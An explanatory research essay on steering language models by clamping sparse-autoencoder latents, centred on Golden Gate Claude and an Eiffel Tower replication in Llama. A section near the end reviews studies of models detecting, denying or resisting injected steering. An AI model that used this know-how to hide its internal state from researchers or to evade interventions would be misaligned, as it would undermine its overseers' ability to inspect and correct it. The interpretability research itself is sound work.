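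This mixing affects the evidence from neighbouring latents because it makes decoder directions more alike. In the toy model, the average absolute cosine similarity between latents was lowest when the number of active latents was correct. In a separate test of how well latents detect known concepts, dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B did best with around 200 active latents. Anthropic's dictionaries had fewer than 300 active latents per token, which may be too few for Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. Anthropic could test this by training dictionaries that allow more active latents. If the bridge and Alcatraz latents became less similar as mixing decreased, the original dictionary was responsible for some of their similarity.

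## What happened when the latent was clamped

To support their claim that the bridge latent influences behaviour, Templeton and colleagues fixed its activation at chosen values and looked at what Claude 3 Sonnet wrote in response to prompts where the latent would normally be off. The results are therefore separate evidence from the texts used to name the latent.

### The procedure

At each token, clamping takes five steps:

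1. Run the model up to its middle layer and take the residual stream vector **x**.
2. Split **x** into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error, which is everything the dictionary failed to capture.
3. In the reconstruction, replace the bridge latent's activation with the chosen value *v* and leave all the other latents as they are.
4. Add the error back unchanged.
5. Run the remaining layers on the new vector.

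Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent at every token, including those in the user's question. They kept the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to capture. Without it, the model might write differently for reasons unrelated to the bridge.

The five steps reduce to one short formula. Let *a*(**x**) be the latent's ordinary activation at the token and **u** its decoder direction, scaled to length one. The new vector is

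$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v - a(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{u}$$

The latent is inactive at most tokens, so *a*(**x**) is zero there. If *m* is the latent's observed maximum, clamping the latent to 10*m* adds 10*m***u** at those tokens, whatever the text is about. At a token where the latent is already at its maximum, clamping adds 9*m***u**.

In the invented three-dimensional dictionary, the token "Bridge" had the vector (3.2, 1.0, 0.1) and the bridge latent had an activation of 3.0. Suppose that 3.0 is also the latent's maximum. Clamping it to 30, ten times that maximum, changes the vector to (30.2, 1.0, 0.1). A token from a recipe with the vector (0, −1, 0.5) becomes (30, −1, 0.5). Clamping raises the cosine between the two tokens' vectors from about −0.25 to 0.998. Three dimensions exaggerate the effect, but the example shows why a large enough clamp leaves later layers with little usable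 information besides the bridge latent's direction.

It also shows that a clamped latent carries no information about the text, because it has the same value at every token.

### One question at ten times the maximum

In the published example, Anthropic asked Claude 3 Sonnet, "what is your physical form?" The model normally replied that it had none because it was an AI model. With the bridge latent clamped to ten times its maximum activation, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself".

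The paper shows only this one transcript for the bridge latent and does not report how often the model answered this way. According to Anthropic's post for general readers, the steered model brought up the bridge in reply to almost any query.

In another of the paper's examples, clamping the transit infrastructure latent to five times its maximum also made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. A mention of a bridge is therefore limited evidence of what a latent represents. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's output is stronger evidence because it names that particular bridge.

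Ten times the maximum is far above any activation seen in the dictionary's training data. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents outside their observed range to get interesting results, but how far outside varied. Twice the maximum was enough for an internal-conflict latent, three times for a code-error latent and five times for a secrecy latent, while a scam-email latent needed ten times.

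They suspect this is because they changed only one latent at a time. In ordinary text, a latent is often active along with others that have related meanings, as the bridge latent is at the token "Bridge". A single latent may need to be unnaturally strong to make up for the absence of the others. But at about 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly.

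### Golden Gate Claude

Later in the week the paper came out, Anthropic put a version of the model with the latent turned up on its public website for 24 hours. It stressed that this "Golden Gate Claude" had received no hidden instruction to play a bridge and no extra training. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If users asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say it looked like the bridge.

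Users saved many other replies. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that it would suit the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included an instruction to wipe away any fog and an assurance that the bridge would stay open to pedestrians.

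In a longer conversation, which riceissa (2024) posted as *golden gate claude, round 1*, the user asked "who are you?" twice. Both times the model answered that it was Claude, an artificial intelligence made by Anthropic, with no physical form. These answers complicate the claim that the model believed it was a bridge. The model then denied being fixated on the bridge, and even denied that it kept mentioning the bridge.

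The user next proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies, and the model lost every round. When asked how it was, it talked about low fog and the marine wind in the Bay Area. When asked where it was, it gave a bright orange colour and churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. In a later round it described the bridge rising to the west.

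In these replies, the model wrote about the bridge's colour, weather and surroundings even though the name was forbidden. This is evidence that clamping does more than make the words "Golden Gate" more likely, but the replies fit a latent for San Francisco just as well as one for the bridge.

The steering also did some damage. A user quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024) found that the model misread questions as well as drifting towards the topic, and wished for a slider to control the strength. Mowshowitz also quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who thought much of the excitement came from people who had never seen steering before. Researchers had already steered smaller models along directions found without an autoencoder, so other latents and methods can also make a model keep returning to a topic.

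### Why the model said it was the bridge

At least three mechanisms could explain why the model said it was the bridge, rather than still presenting itself as an AI but talking about the bridge too much. These mechanisms may work together.

The question may explain much of the answer. "What is your physical form?" calls for a physical object, and the clamped direction supplies one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a parallel case. If we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love", it may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then finish with "love", without having recognised anything about its own state beforehand. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" could arise in the same way, with the direction supplying the object as it supplied a pelican's name.

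The vector's position may also matter, because clamping adds it at every token, including the word "your" and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Later layers can use those tokens to determine who is speaking, and with the latent clamped, the tokens would also carry information about the bridge. Another experiment by Templeton and colleagues shows that activity in the middle layer can change the model's account of itself. They clamped a latent for dialogue and assistants, 1M/80091, to minus two times its maximum and asked the model who it was. It replied that it was a person who was there to help. The pelican with suspension cables also fits this mechanism, since the model seems to have given the bridge's properties to whatever the text was about.

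Clamping may also just make bridge words more likely, with the model then producing text that makes sense of them. After the words "I am the Golden", a speech by the bridge is a natural continuation. Claude 3 Sonnet could draw on its representation of inanimate objects that show desires or sentience, for which the largest dictionary contains a latent. In riceissa's conversation, the model produced explanations of this kind after the fact. When asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it replied that it had decided to be whimsical and pretend that it was in San Francisco.

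The two answers to "who are you?" are evidence against the second mechanism as a full explanation, because the model still called itself Claude when the vector was present on the tokens that referred to the assistant. But Anthropic's announcement did not give the clamping strength used in the demonstration, which may have been below ten times the latent's maximum activation.

Clamping the latent at only some of the tokens would separate the mechanisms better. These are the results each one predicts for the question about physical form, if it works alone:

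| Test | Slot filling | Tokens for the assistant | Promoted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp only the reply, leaving out "I" and "my" | "I am the bridge" | Ordinary answer | "I am the bridge" |
| Clamp only the tokens in the prompt that refer to the assistant | Ordinary answer | "I am the bridge" | Ordinary answer |
| Clamp only the reply, and ask "Do you ever sleep?" instead | Little or no talk of being a bridge | Talk of being a bridge only through "I" and "my" | Bridge words appear, and the model may explain them by speaking as the bridge |
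| No clamping, but start the reply with "I am the Golden" | The model corrects itself | The model corrects itself | The model carries on as the bridge |

Steering only the reply is the simplest of these tests, but it isn't enough on its own because the reply also contains words that refer to the assistant. Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent at every token, so their transcript fits all three mechanisms.

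### An Eiffel Tower in Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He searched Neuronpedia for latents about the Eiffel Tower and found one clear candidate, number 21576, in layer 15, near the middle of the model. The examples that activate it most strongly all mention the tower, and its highest recorded activation is 4.77.

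Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that this latent's decoder direction would promote if it were applied directly to the output. They include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", all with tiny weights, and none relates to Paris or towers. Later layers must therefore turn the direction into talk of the Eiffel Tower. This is evidence against the simplest version of the promoted-words mechanism, in which the direction itself makes those words more likely, although the evidence comes from a different model and latent.

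Louapre first added the decoder direction, scaled to length one and multiplied by a strength α. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at α = 8, and its answer was repetitive gibberish at α = 11. But when he asked for business ideas, there was no obvious effect at α = 8, and the model clearly mentioned the tower at α = 11.

Llama claimed to be the object at a lower strength than it mentioned the object irrelevantly. The reverse happened in riceissa's conversation, where the model constantly mentioned the bridge but still said it was Claude. Slot filling could explain the Llama result, since a question about identity leaves more room for an object than a request for business ideas does. The result also shows that claiming to be a landmark is not unique to Claude 3 Sonnet or to the bridge latent.

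To find the best strength, Louapre ran 50 prompts at each of a range of values. Another language model, GPT-OSS, graded every reply from 0 to 2 on whether it referred to the tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. He combined the three grades into a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3}$$

If any grade was zero, he counted the whole score as zero. A fluent, helpful reply that never mentioned the tower therefore scored zero, as did gibberish about the tower.

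| Strength α | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Almost the same as the unsteered model |
| 5 to 10 | More mentions of the tower, with worse fluency and instruction following |
| Above 10 | Fewer mentions, then repetition such as "E E E E" |

The best value was 8.5, about half the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer. On 400 further prompts, replies at this strength averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three grades, averaged over all replies, was 0.44. It would have been 1.0 if every reply had received those three average grades, so many replies must have failed completely on at least one measure. An unsteered model told to mention the tower in every reply scored 1.67.

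In Llama, the useful strength was 1.8 times the latent's maximum of 4.77, and anything above about 20, or four times the maximum, nearly always produced gibberish. Louapre could not explain why Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated ten times the maximum. Part of the reason may be that the same multiple can be a larger change in one dictionary than in another. In Llama, the maximum is about a third of the typical vector length, so ten times the maximum would be more than three times as long as the vector it was changing. If the bridge latent's maximum is a smaller share of the vector length in Claude 3 Sonnet, ten times the maximum would be a proportionally smaller change there.

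Louapre then compared adding with clamping, which differ only where the latent is already active. On a token where it is at 4.77, adding 8.5 brings it to about 13.3, well into the range that produced gibberish, whereas clamping holds it at 8.5. Clamping left fluency about the same, although avoiding such high activations might be expected to improve it. It did improve mentions of the tower, and Louapre suggests that this may be because clamping counteracts other latents that suppress the topic, but he did not test this. Under Anthropic's formula, a stronger push would not explain the improvement, because activations cannot be negative and so clamping never pushes harder than adding the same value. His result also disagrees with AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods from earlier in 2025, which found clamping less effective than adding in Google's Gemma models. A lower sampling temperature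 and a penalty for repeated tokens made the replies more fluent.

Finally, Louapre tried steering several latents together. He had found 19 latents for the Eiffel Tower in seven layers, and he used an automatic search to set the strengths of two and then eight of them. The combinations did only marginally better than a single latent. This does not necessarily contradict Templeton and colleagues' guess that one latent needs an extreme value because the latents that usually activate with it are missing. They had in mind latents like those for Paris, towers and famous landmarks, which Louapre had discarded. As he suggests, his eight latents may have duplicated one another.

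### Can a model notice or resist the steering?

Golden Gate Claude sometimes commented on its own fixation, but this is poor evidence that it could detect the internal change. Lindsey points out that a model steered to obsess about something may recognize the obsession after a few sentences by reading its own text. In riceissa's conversation, the model denied the fixation at first and acknowledged its slips only when the user pointed them out.

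Lindsey's experiments remove this shortcut. He told a model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activity, added the vector for a concept on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. For the concept of capital letters, he made the vector by subtracting the model's activity on ordinary text from its activity on text in capitals. Pushing a model towards a word does not by itself make it say that it notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models tested, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it. The other models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, succeeded less often or not at all.

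Another of Lindsey's experiments may help explain why Sonnet said it was the bridge. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's response and asked about it in the next turn. Opus called the word an accident, but when he also injected a vector for bread at an earlier point in the conversation, it accepted the word as intentional. Clamping the bridge latent at every token could similarly make Sonnet less likely to treat a stray "Golden Gate" as a mistake and more likely to build on it.

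Later studies disagree about how much models detect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection with no false alarms, and traced the ability mostly to the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). Their models could often tell that something was unusual but not say what, and tended to guess common words such as "apple". If so, a model that answers "yes" may be responding to the disturbance rather than its content, and its answer would be weak evidence of what a direction represents.

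A model's replies can also understate what it detects. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's replies denied any injection, although signals of the injection were clear in its residual stream and faded in the final layers. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how such introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and raised false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. Training helps even more. Rivera and Africa (2026), cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, fine-tuned models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. These models correctly named concepts absent from their fine-tuning 71.2% of the time.

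Some models also recover while they are still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them with latents unrelated to those subjects. For each latent, they chose a strength at which the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while strengthening a latent for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, said it had made a mistake, and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

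Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in under 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. When Llama 3.3 70B was instructed to stop and get back on track after going off-topic, its restart rate rose to 31.7%.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for latents involved in the recovery. They found 26 in Llama 3.3 70B whose activity differed depending on whether the answer matched the question. Setting these to zero cut successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random latents to zero did not reduce restarts. Most of the ability to recover remained, and the researchers do not claim to have found a dedicated detector.

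Another test separated the effect of steering from the effect of reading off-topic text. The researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself 2% to 3% of the time, and about 50% of those corrections succeeded. Steering therefore both led the model off topic and made it less likely to return. If the same holds for Claude 3 Sonnet, it would help explain why Golden Gate Claude kept promising to avoid the bridge and then mentioning it again.

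## What steering does and does not show about meaning

A latent could respond reliably to the bridge and still do nothing in the model. Templeton and colleagues ran their steering experiments partly to rule this out, and they took the results as compelling evidence that their labels match how Claude 3 Sonnet uses its latents. For the bridge latent, the argument runs as follows:

1. The researchers chose the label "Golden Gate Bridge" only from what activates the latent.
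2. When they clamped the latent on prompts where it is normally off, the model talked about the bridge.
3. A latent that merely accompanied mentions of the bridge would not have this effect.
4. So the latent is part of how the model represents the bridge, and the model uses it that way.

The paper does not state the third premise, but the argument needs it. Anthropic came close to stating it in the post for general readers, where it inferred from steering that the features "aren't just correlated" with concepts in the text. It also cautioned there that we can know which representations a model has without knowing how the model uses them, and that researchers would still have to find the circuits involved.

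The argument gets most of its strength from the first premise, which makes the label a prediction about the latent's effects. The largest dictionary has about 12 million working latents, and hardly any of them would make the model name this particular bridge. If the label were unrelated to the latent's effects, the two would be very unlikely to match.

But what activates the latent and what it makes the model write are not fully independent, because text about the bridge usually continues with more text about the bridge. Training fits the decoder direction to the residual stream at tokens where the latent is active, so the direction resembles what the model computes partway through a passage about the bridge, when it is about to write more about it. Adding that direction during a conversation about pretzels gives later layers some of the activity that normally precedes text about the bridge.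 The concept reading and the output reading therefore both predict that the model will start writing about the bridge.

The second premise is also true, although the only published evidence for it is one transcript and a day of public use. The third premise is the argument's main weakness.

### Other directions can steer too

If many directions make a model talk about the bridge, successful steering does not show that the latent, rather than another direction, is the model's representation of the bridge. Templeton and colleagues compared seven latents that had steered well with alternative directions for the same concepts. They built each alternative by the subtraction described earlier, using only one or two texts of each kind, and tuned its strength by hand.

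The comparison covered seven concepts, which did not include the Golden Gate Bridge. For gender bias and agreement, the rival steered about as well as the latent. For the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the latent steered usefully.

This comparison favoured the latents because the researchers included only latents that had already succeeded and gave each competing method very few examples to learn from. They acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more data.

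Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, gave the rivals more data. For each of 500 concepts they had a language model write 72 responses that contained the concept, and they paired these with 72 that did not. (Their diagram of the process happens to use the Golden Gate Bridge as its example.) They tested how well each method detected the concept in new text and how well it steered two Gemma 2 models, using the harmonic mean of three grades that Louapre also used for his Eiffel Tower latent. These are averages over two layers in each model:

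| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| A direction trained to both detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Simple subtraction beat the latents by a modest margin when it used 144 examples instead of a handful, but both did far worse than a prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute the latents' poor scores partly to their automatic labels, which often describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. Louapre's Eiffel Tower latent, which he picked by hand, averaged 0.44 on the same kind of score, though with a different model and judge.

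Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled Gemma latents by matching their activity to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. Steering with these latents came close to the performance of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not to that of prompting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour were not the best for steering it, and that latents whose directions lay close to that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well. So even within one dictionary, several latents may have much the same effect.

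In the earlier example, text about the bridge produced **p** + **c**, where **p** is the landmark direction and **c** is the bridge's own, and text about Alcatraz produced only **p**. Subtracting activity on recipes, which produce neither, from activity on bridge text gives **p** + **c**. Subtracting activity on Alcatraz text instead gives **c**. Steering with either result would probably make the model talk about the bridge, even though the two directions represent different things. Successful steering with either one would therefore not show which the model uses, or whether the latent is closer to **p** + **c** or to **c**.

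This objection applies only when two quite different directions work equally well, so that steering gives no reason to prefer one over the other. If the latent and a rival have a cosine of 0.95, they are nearly the same direction, and the success of one supports the other. Templeton and colleagues did not report cosines between their latents and the rival directions.

### What activates a latent and what it does

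Clamping uses only the decoder direction, while the label depends on the encoder. The last two rows of the AxBench table show that better detection need not improve steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, almost as high as any method's, but steering got slightly worse.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found a similar gap in Claude 3 Sonnet itself. It tested 29 latents related to social bias and politics, varying the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measuring accuracy on two tests of general and medical knowledge. For all 29 latents, accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If these factors are multiples of the maximum activation, as in the original paper, the bridge transcript was produced with a factor well outside the range in which the model works normally.

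Within the range, many effects fitted the labels. Strengthening a latent for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, for example. Other effects did not:

- Moving a latent for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10%, but raised its age-bias score by 13%.
- The anti-abortion latent raised anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a latent specifically about immigration raised them by only 4%.

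The first result shows that a single transcript can miss some of a latent's effects. The original paper had illustrated a latent with the same label by clamping it to five times its maximum and asking the model to finish a sentence about a nurse. The model chose "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women, which seemed to confirm the label. A reader could not have told from that transcript that the latent might also affect answers about old people. Anthropic concluded that there is a "disconnect" between the contexts that activate a latent and the behaviour it produces. An equivalent test of the bridge latent would ask the steered model several hundred ordinary questions and count its mentions of Alcatraz, the Bay Bridge and San Francisco in general, as well as the Golden Gate Bridge.

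Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tried to measure the two roles separately. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it acted directly on the model's output. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how likely a token on the list becomes when the latent is strengthened on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". A latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary" and had a high input score, but strengthening it only made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a later layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

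Latents rarely scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the average AxBench score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later one. Their headline two- to threefold improvement is relative to the lower scores in the AxBench paper, not their own unfiltered run. The filter also drops the concepts whose latents steer badly, so it selects latents that steer well but doesn't improve the others.

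The bridge latent comes from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and both scores were low in Gemma's middle layers. Middle-layer latents can still be useful for steering. Louapre's Eiffel Tower latent steered Llama even though the tokens it promoted directly were unrelated to towers, so its output score would probably have been close to zero. Both scores rely on the tokens a direction promotes directly and don't measure its effects through later layers. A latent for a subject, rather than a word, may well depend on those later layers.

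A latent's effect can also change with the strength of steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) argues that the usual check on a label covers one cell of a grid, where the rows are the things one can steer with (one latent, several latents together, or a random direction) and the columns are the strengths. The bridge transcript is one such cell, with a single latent at ten times its maximum.

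One latent in Gemma 2 2B activates most strongly on disclaimers, such as the statement that the model is an AI without feelings. Without steering, 97% of the model's replies to open-ended questions about its interests contained a disclaimer. Steering against the latent's direction at moderate strength lowered the share to 61%, which fits the "disclaimer" label. But the share of replies that spoke as "we" also rose from 6% to 100%, which the label would not lead a reader to expect. The text remained as varied and fluent as usual. In Qwen3-1.7B, *strengthening* a disclaimer latent reduced disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% and replaced them with remarks about deep contemplation, though most of those replies were very repetitive.

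Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not know how common such switches are. They screened 50 latents in Qwen and found no other convincing case, but Qwen's text broke down at the strengths where a switch might have appeared. The standard checks for broken text did not detect this, even in replies with only a third of the usual variety of words. A full set of replies with the bridge latent set from half to ten times its maximum would show whether the model talks about the same thing throughout.

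The same study tested whether a large push in any direction would have similar effects. In Qwen, the researchers suppressed three related latents together, and 7 of 72 replies filled up with meaningless codes. A recipe for tomato soup, for example, listed "Vc. 100+" as an ingredient. They then tried 50 random directions, scaled to distort the residual stream by the same amount. Only 6 of 2,400 replies contained such codes, and most of the recipes they checked were still recipes. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing a single latent broke 12.5% of the replies to everyday requests, while random pushes of the same size broke none. So the effect of a push depends on its direction as well as its size. Random pushes still did some harm, since in Qwen they reduced the model's usual variety of words by about a third.

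The bridge latent would almost certainly pass a comparison with random directions, because a random direction is unlikely to make the model talk about one particular bridge. Comparing it with related latents, such as those for Alcatraz, San Francisco, famous landmarks and phrases containing "Golden Gate", would be more informative. If clamping the landmark latent also made the model say it was the Golden Gate Bridge, the original transcript would be much weaker evidence for the concept reading.

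### A large clamp also moves the model along other directions

Related directions matter for another reason, which is that the clamp itself pushes along them. Let **u** be the bridge latent's decoder direction and **n** that of a neighbour such as Alcatraz, both scaled to length one, and suppose that their cosine is 0.4. (The number is invented.) Clamping the bridge latent to 10*m* where it is normally off adds 10*m***u** to the residual stream. The part of this that lies along the neighbour's direction is

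$$10m\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{n}) = 10m \times 0.4 = 4m$$

If the neighbour's maximum is also *m*, the clamp moves the residual stream four times as far along the Alcatraz direction as any text about Alcatraz does. At an ordinary activation of *m*, the bridge latent would move it only 0.4*m* in that direction, which is within the neighbour's normal range. The clamp has the same effect to some degree along the directions of the bridge latent's many other neighbours, so the steered model may be responding to San Francisco and tourism as well as to the bridge.

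We can't learn from this calculation what later layers do with the push. In the invented dictionary from earlier, the San Francisco latent had a cosine of 0.6 with the bridge latent. Clamping the bridge latent changed the vector at "Bridge" from (3.2, 1.0, 0.1) to (30.2, 1.0, 0.1). Along the San Francisco latent's decoder direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), the vector's component rose from 2.0 to 18.2. But that latent's encoder weights were (−0.2, 0, 1), so its encoder now computes −6.04 + 0.1 = −5.94, which ReLU turns into zero. Clamping would therefore greatly strengthen the San Francisco signal for a later layer that reads along the decoder direction, but a layer that reads as the encoder does would get no signal. We don't know which is closer to what Claude 3 Sonnet does.

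Most language models also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. If the original vector has length 10 and the clamp adds a perpendicular vector of length 30, the total length is about 31.6. After rescaling, the original content is about a third of its usual size. This could make the model's answer stray from the question, whatever the added direction represents.

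An experiment could separate the bridge from its neighbour. The direction **u** splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$\mathbf{u} = 0.4\,\mathbf{n} + 0.92\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here **w** also has length one and does not overlap with the Alcatraz direction. The researchers could steer once with 9.2*m***w** and once with 4*m***n**. If the first made the model claim to be the bridge and the second made it talk about a prison island, the overlap with Alcatraz would not explain the original result. If the first had no effect, the latent's influence would depend on something it shares with Alcatraz. If the latent had many neighbours, the researchers would remove all the shared parts at once, though removing too many could leave little of the bridge direction.

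### Forcing a latent on and switching it off

Even a perfectly clean steering result would show only that forcing the latent on is sufficient to make the model talk about the bridge, not that the model needs the latent when it ordinarily deals with the bridge. The standard test of necessity is ablation, and Templeton and colleagues did not report ablating the bridge latent.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* does report ablations on two other prompts. In the one about Kobe Bryant, setting to zero the latents for the steps between the player and the state capital moved the model towards the wrong answer. Activation alone would not have identified these latents, since the Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activation across the whole prompt and the California latent 97th.

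In the other prompt, John says that he wants to be alone right now, and the model has to complete "John feels" with "sad" or "happy". The two latents with the largest effects on the answer were one for expressing a wish to be alone and one for expressions of sadness. Some of the most active latents were for the word "alone" and for "be" in phrases like "want to be", but they had much less effect on the answer.

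Ablation is slow because it requires a new run of the model for every latent at every token. Attribution is a quicker estimate. Let *g* be the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the alternative. Then

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\nabla g)$$

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the latent's activation, **u**<sub>i</sub> is its decoder direction and ∇*g* records how fast the gap changes with each number in the residual stream. Suppose that the bridge latent has an activation of 3 on the question about the suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay, and that each unit along its direction widens the gap between 1937 and 1936 by 0.2. Its attribution is then 0.6. Actually setting it to zero might narrow the gap by only 0.4, because the rate of change need not stay the same all the way down to zero.

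Across the two prompts, attribution correlated with the effect of ablation at about 0.81, compared with the 0.12 given earlier for activation. The bridge latent's attribution on a few dozen questions about the bridge would therefore be a much better indicator than its activation of how much the model relies on the latent, and measuring it would take little compute.

These methods have weaknesses too. The results depended on which wrong answer the researchers used for comparison. With some choices, the important latents were only broadly related to trivia questions or places, perhaps because those latents led the model to answer with a city name. On other prompts, the important latents mostly reflected the input or the output. The researchers took this as a sign that the interesting steps happened in other layers.

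Ablating one latent can also fail to reveal a role that several latents share. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of their three Qwen latents at moderate strength, recipes and instructions for changing a tyre remained intact. Suppressing all three at that strength ruined them. Across 360 replies, suppressing five other sets of three latents, matched for size and overlap, never produced the meaningless codes that suppressing the original three did. An experimenter should therefore ablate the bridge latent both alone and together with the latents that accompany it.

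Templeton and colleagues reported both steering and attribution evidence for another latent, 1M/697189, which is active on the names of functions in code that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. When they clamped it to five times its maximum on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. Strongly activating the latent was therefore sufficient to make the model treat this code as addition. The latent was also among the ten with the highest attributions when the model worked out the result of code that did involve addition, which is evidence that the model uses it without intervention. The published evidence for the bridge latent includes steering results but no comparable attribution results.

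### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

Ablation shows whether a latent matters, but it is an imprecise way to find out what the latent contributes. A more precise method is to replace one piece of information with another and check that only the answers that depend on it change. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for this, tests whether an interpretability method can find the part of a model's activity that holds one attribute of an entity, separately from its other attributes. For example, successfully changing the continent for Paris to Asia should make the model place the city in Asia but still say that people there speak French.

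The benchmark compares five families of methods on Llama 2 7B. The best results came from a version of distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of the model's activity to swap by training on swaps. This version was trained to change the chosen attribute and preserve the rest at the same time. Some attributes were harder to separate than others, and the separation emerged gradually over the model's layers.

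A sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the residual stream with few active latents. It can do this well even if its latents don't correspond to separate facts, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that swapping one latent would change one fact.

For the bridge latent, a swap could distinguish a representation of the whole bridge from a representation of one of its properties. Suppose that the dictionary also has a latent for the Brooklyn Bridge, which is in New York and opened in 1883. An experimenter could take questions about the Golden Gate Bridge, set its latent to zero and set the Brooklyn latent to a normal activation in its place:

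| If the bridge latent represents | City | Opening year |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge as a whole | New York | 1883 |
| Being in San Francisco | New York, or unsure | Still 1937 |
| A tendency to mention the bridge | Still San Francisco | Still 1937 |

The first row assumes that the Brooklyn latent represents the Brooklyn Bridge as a whole and that no other latent keeps supplying the Golden Gate Bridge's identity. The latent for "Golden Gate" phrases might well do so, which is a reason to use descriptions that avoid the name. A latent that passed this test would not isolate one attribute, so it would fail RAVEL's test for an attribute such as location. That failure would support the concept reading, because a representation of a particular thing should carry all its properties.

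### The best defence of the steering evidence

None of these objections explains why the model responded to the latent as it did. Anthropic finished training Claude 3 Sonnet before it trained the dictionary, so the later layers could not have learned to respond to the latent itself. They responded to its direction as they had learned to respond to similar activity during their own training. In the public demonstration, one fixed vector led the model to mention different and mostly appropriate facts in each context, such as the toll in answer to a question about money and fog in a game that banned the bridge's name.

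The simplest explanation is that activity along this direction normally marks the bridge as relevant, and later layers use that signal to retrieve whatever the task requires. A direction that only promoted the words "Golden Gate" would not explain the toll or the pelican with suspension cables. The output reading can explain these replies only if the "push towards bridge talk" includes access to the model's stored information about the bridge. That version is close to the concept reading, and the two differ only on whether the model also uses the direction when it is answering a question rather than changing the subject.

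As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, steering also has the advantage of being a causal experiment that does not depend on a list of activating texts. A label based on such a list can be an accident of the dataset people searched for examples, as happened with the BERT neurons. In their tests, latents they had selected only by what activated them often did steer the model towards the matching subject. What activates a latent can differ from the effect of steering with it, but agreement between the two is still some evidence of what the latent represents.

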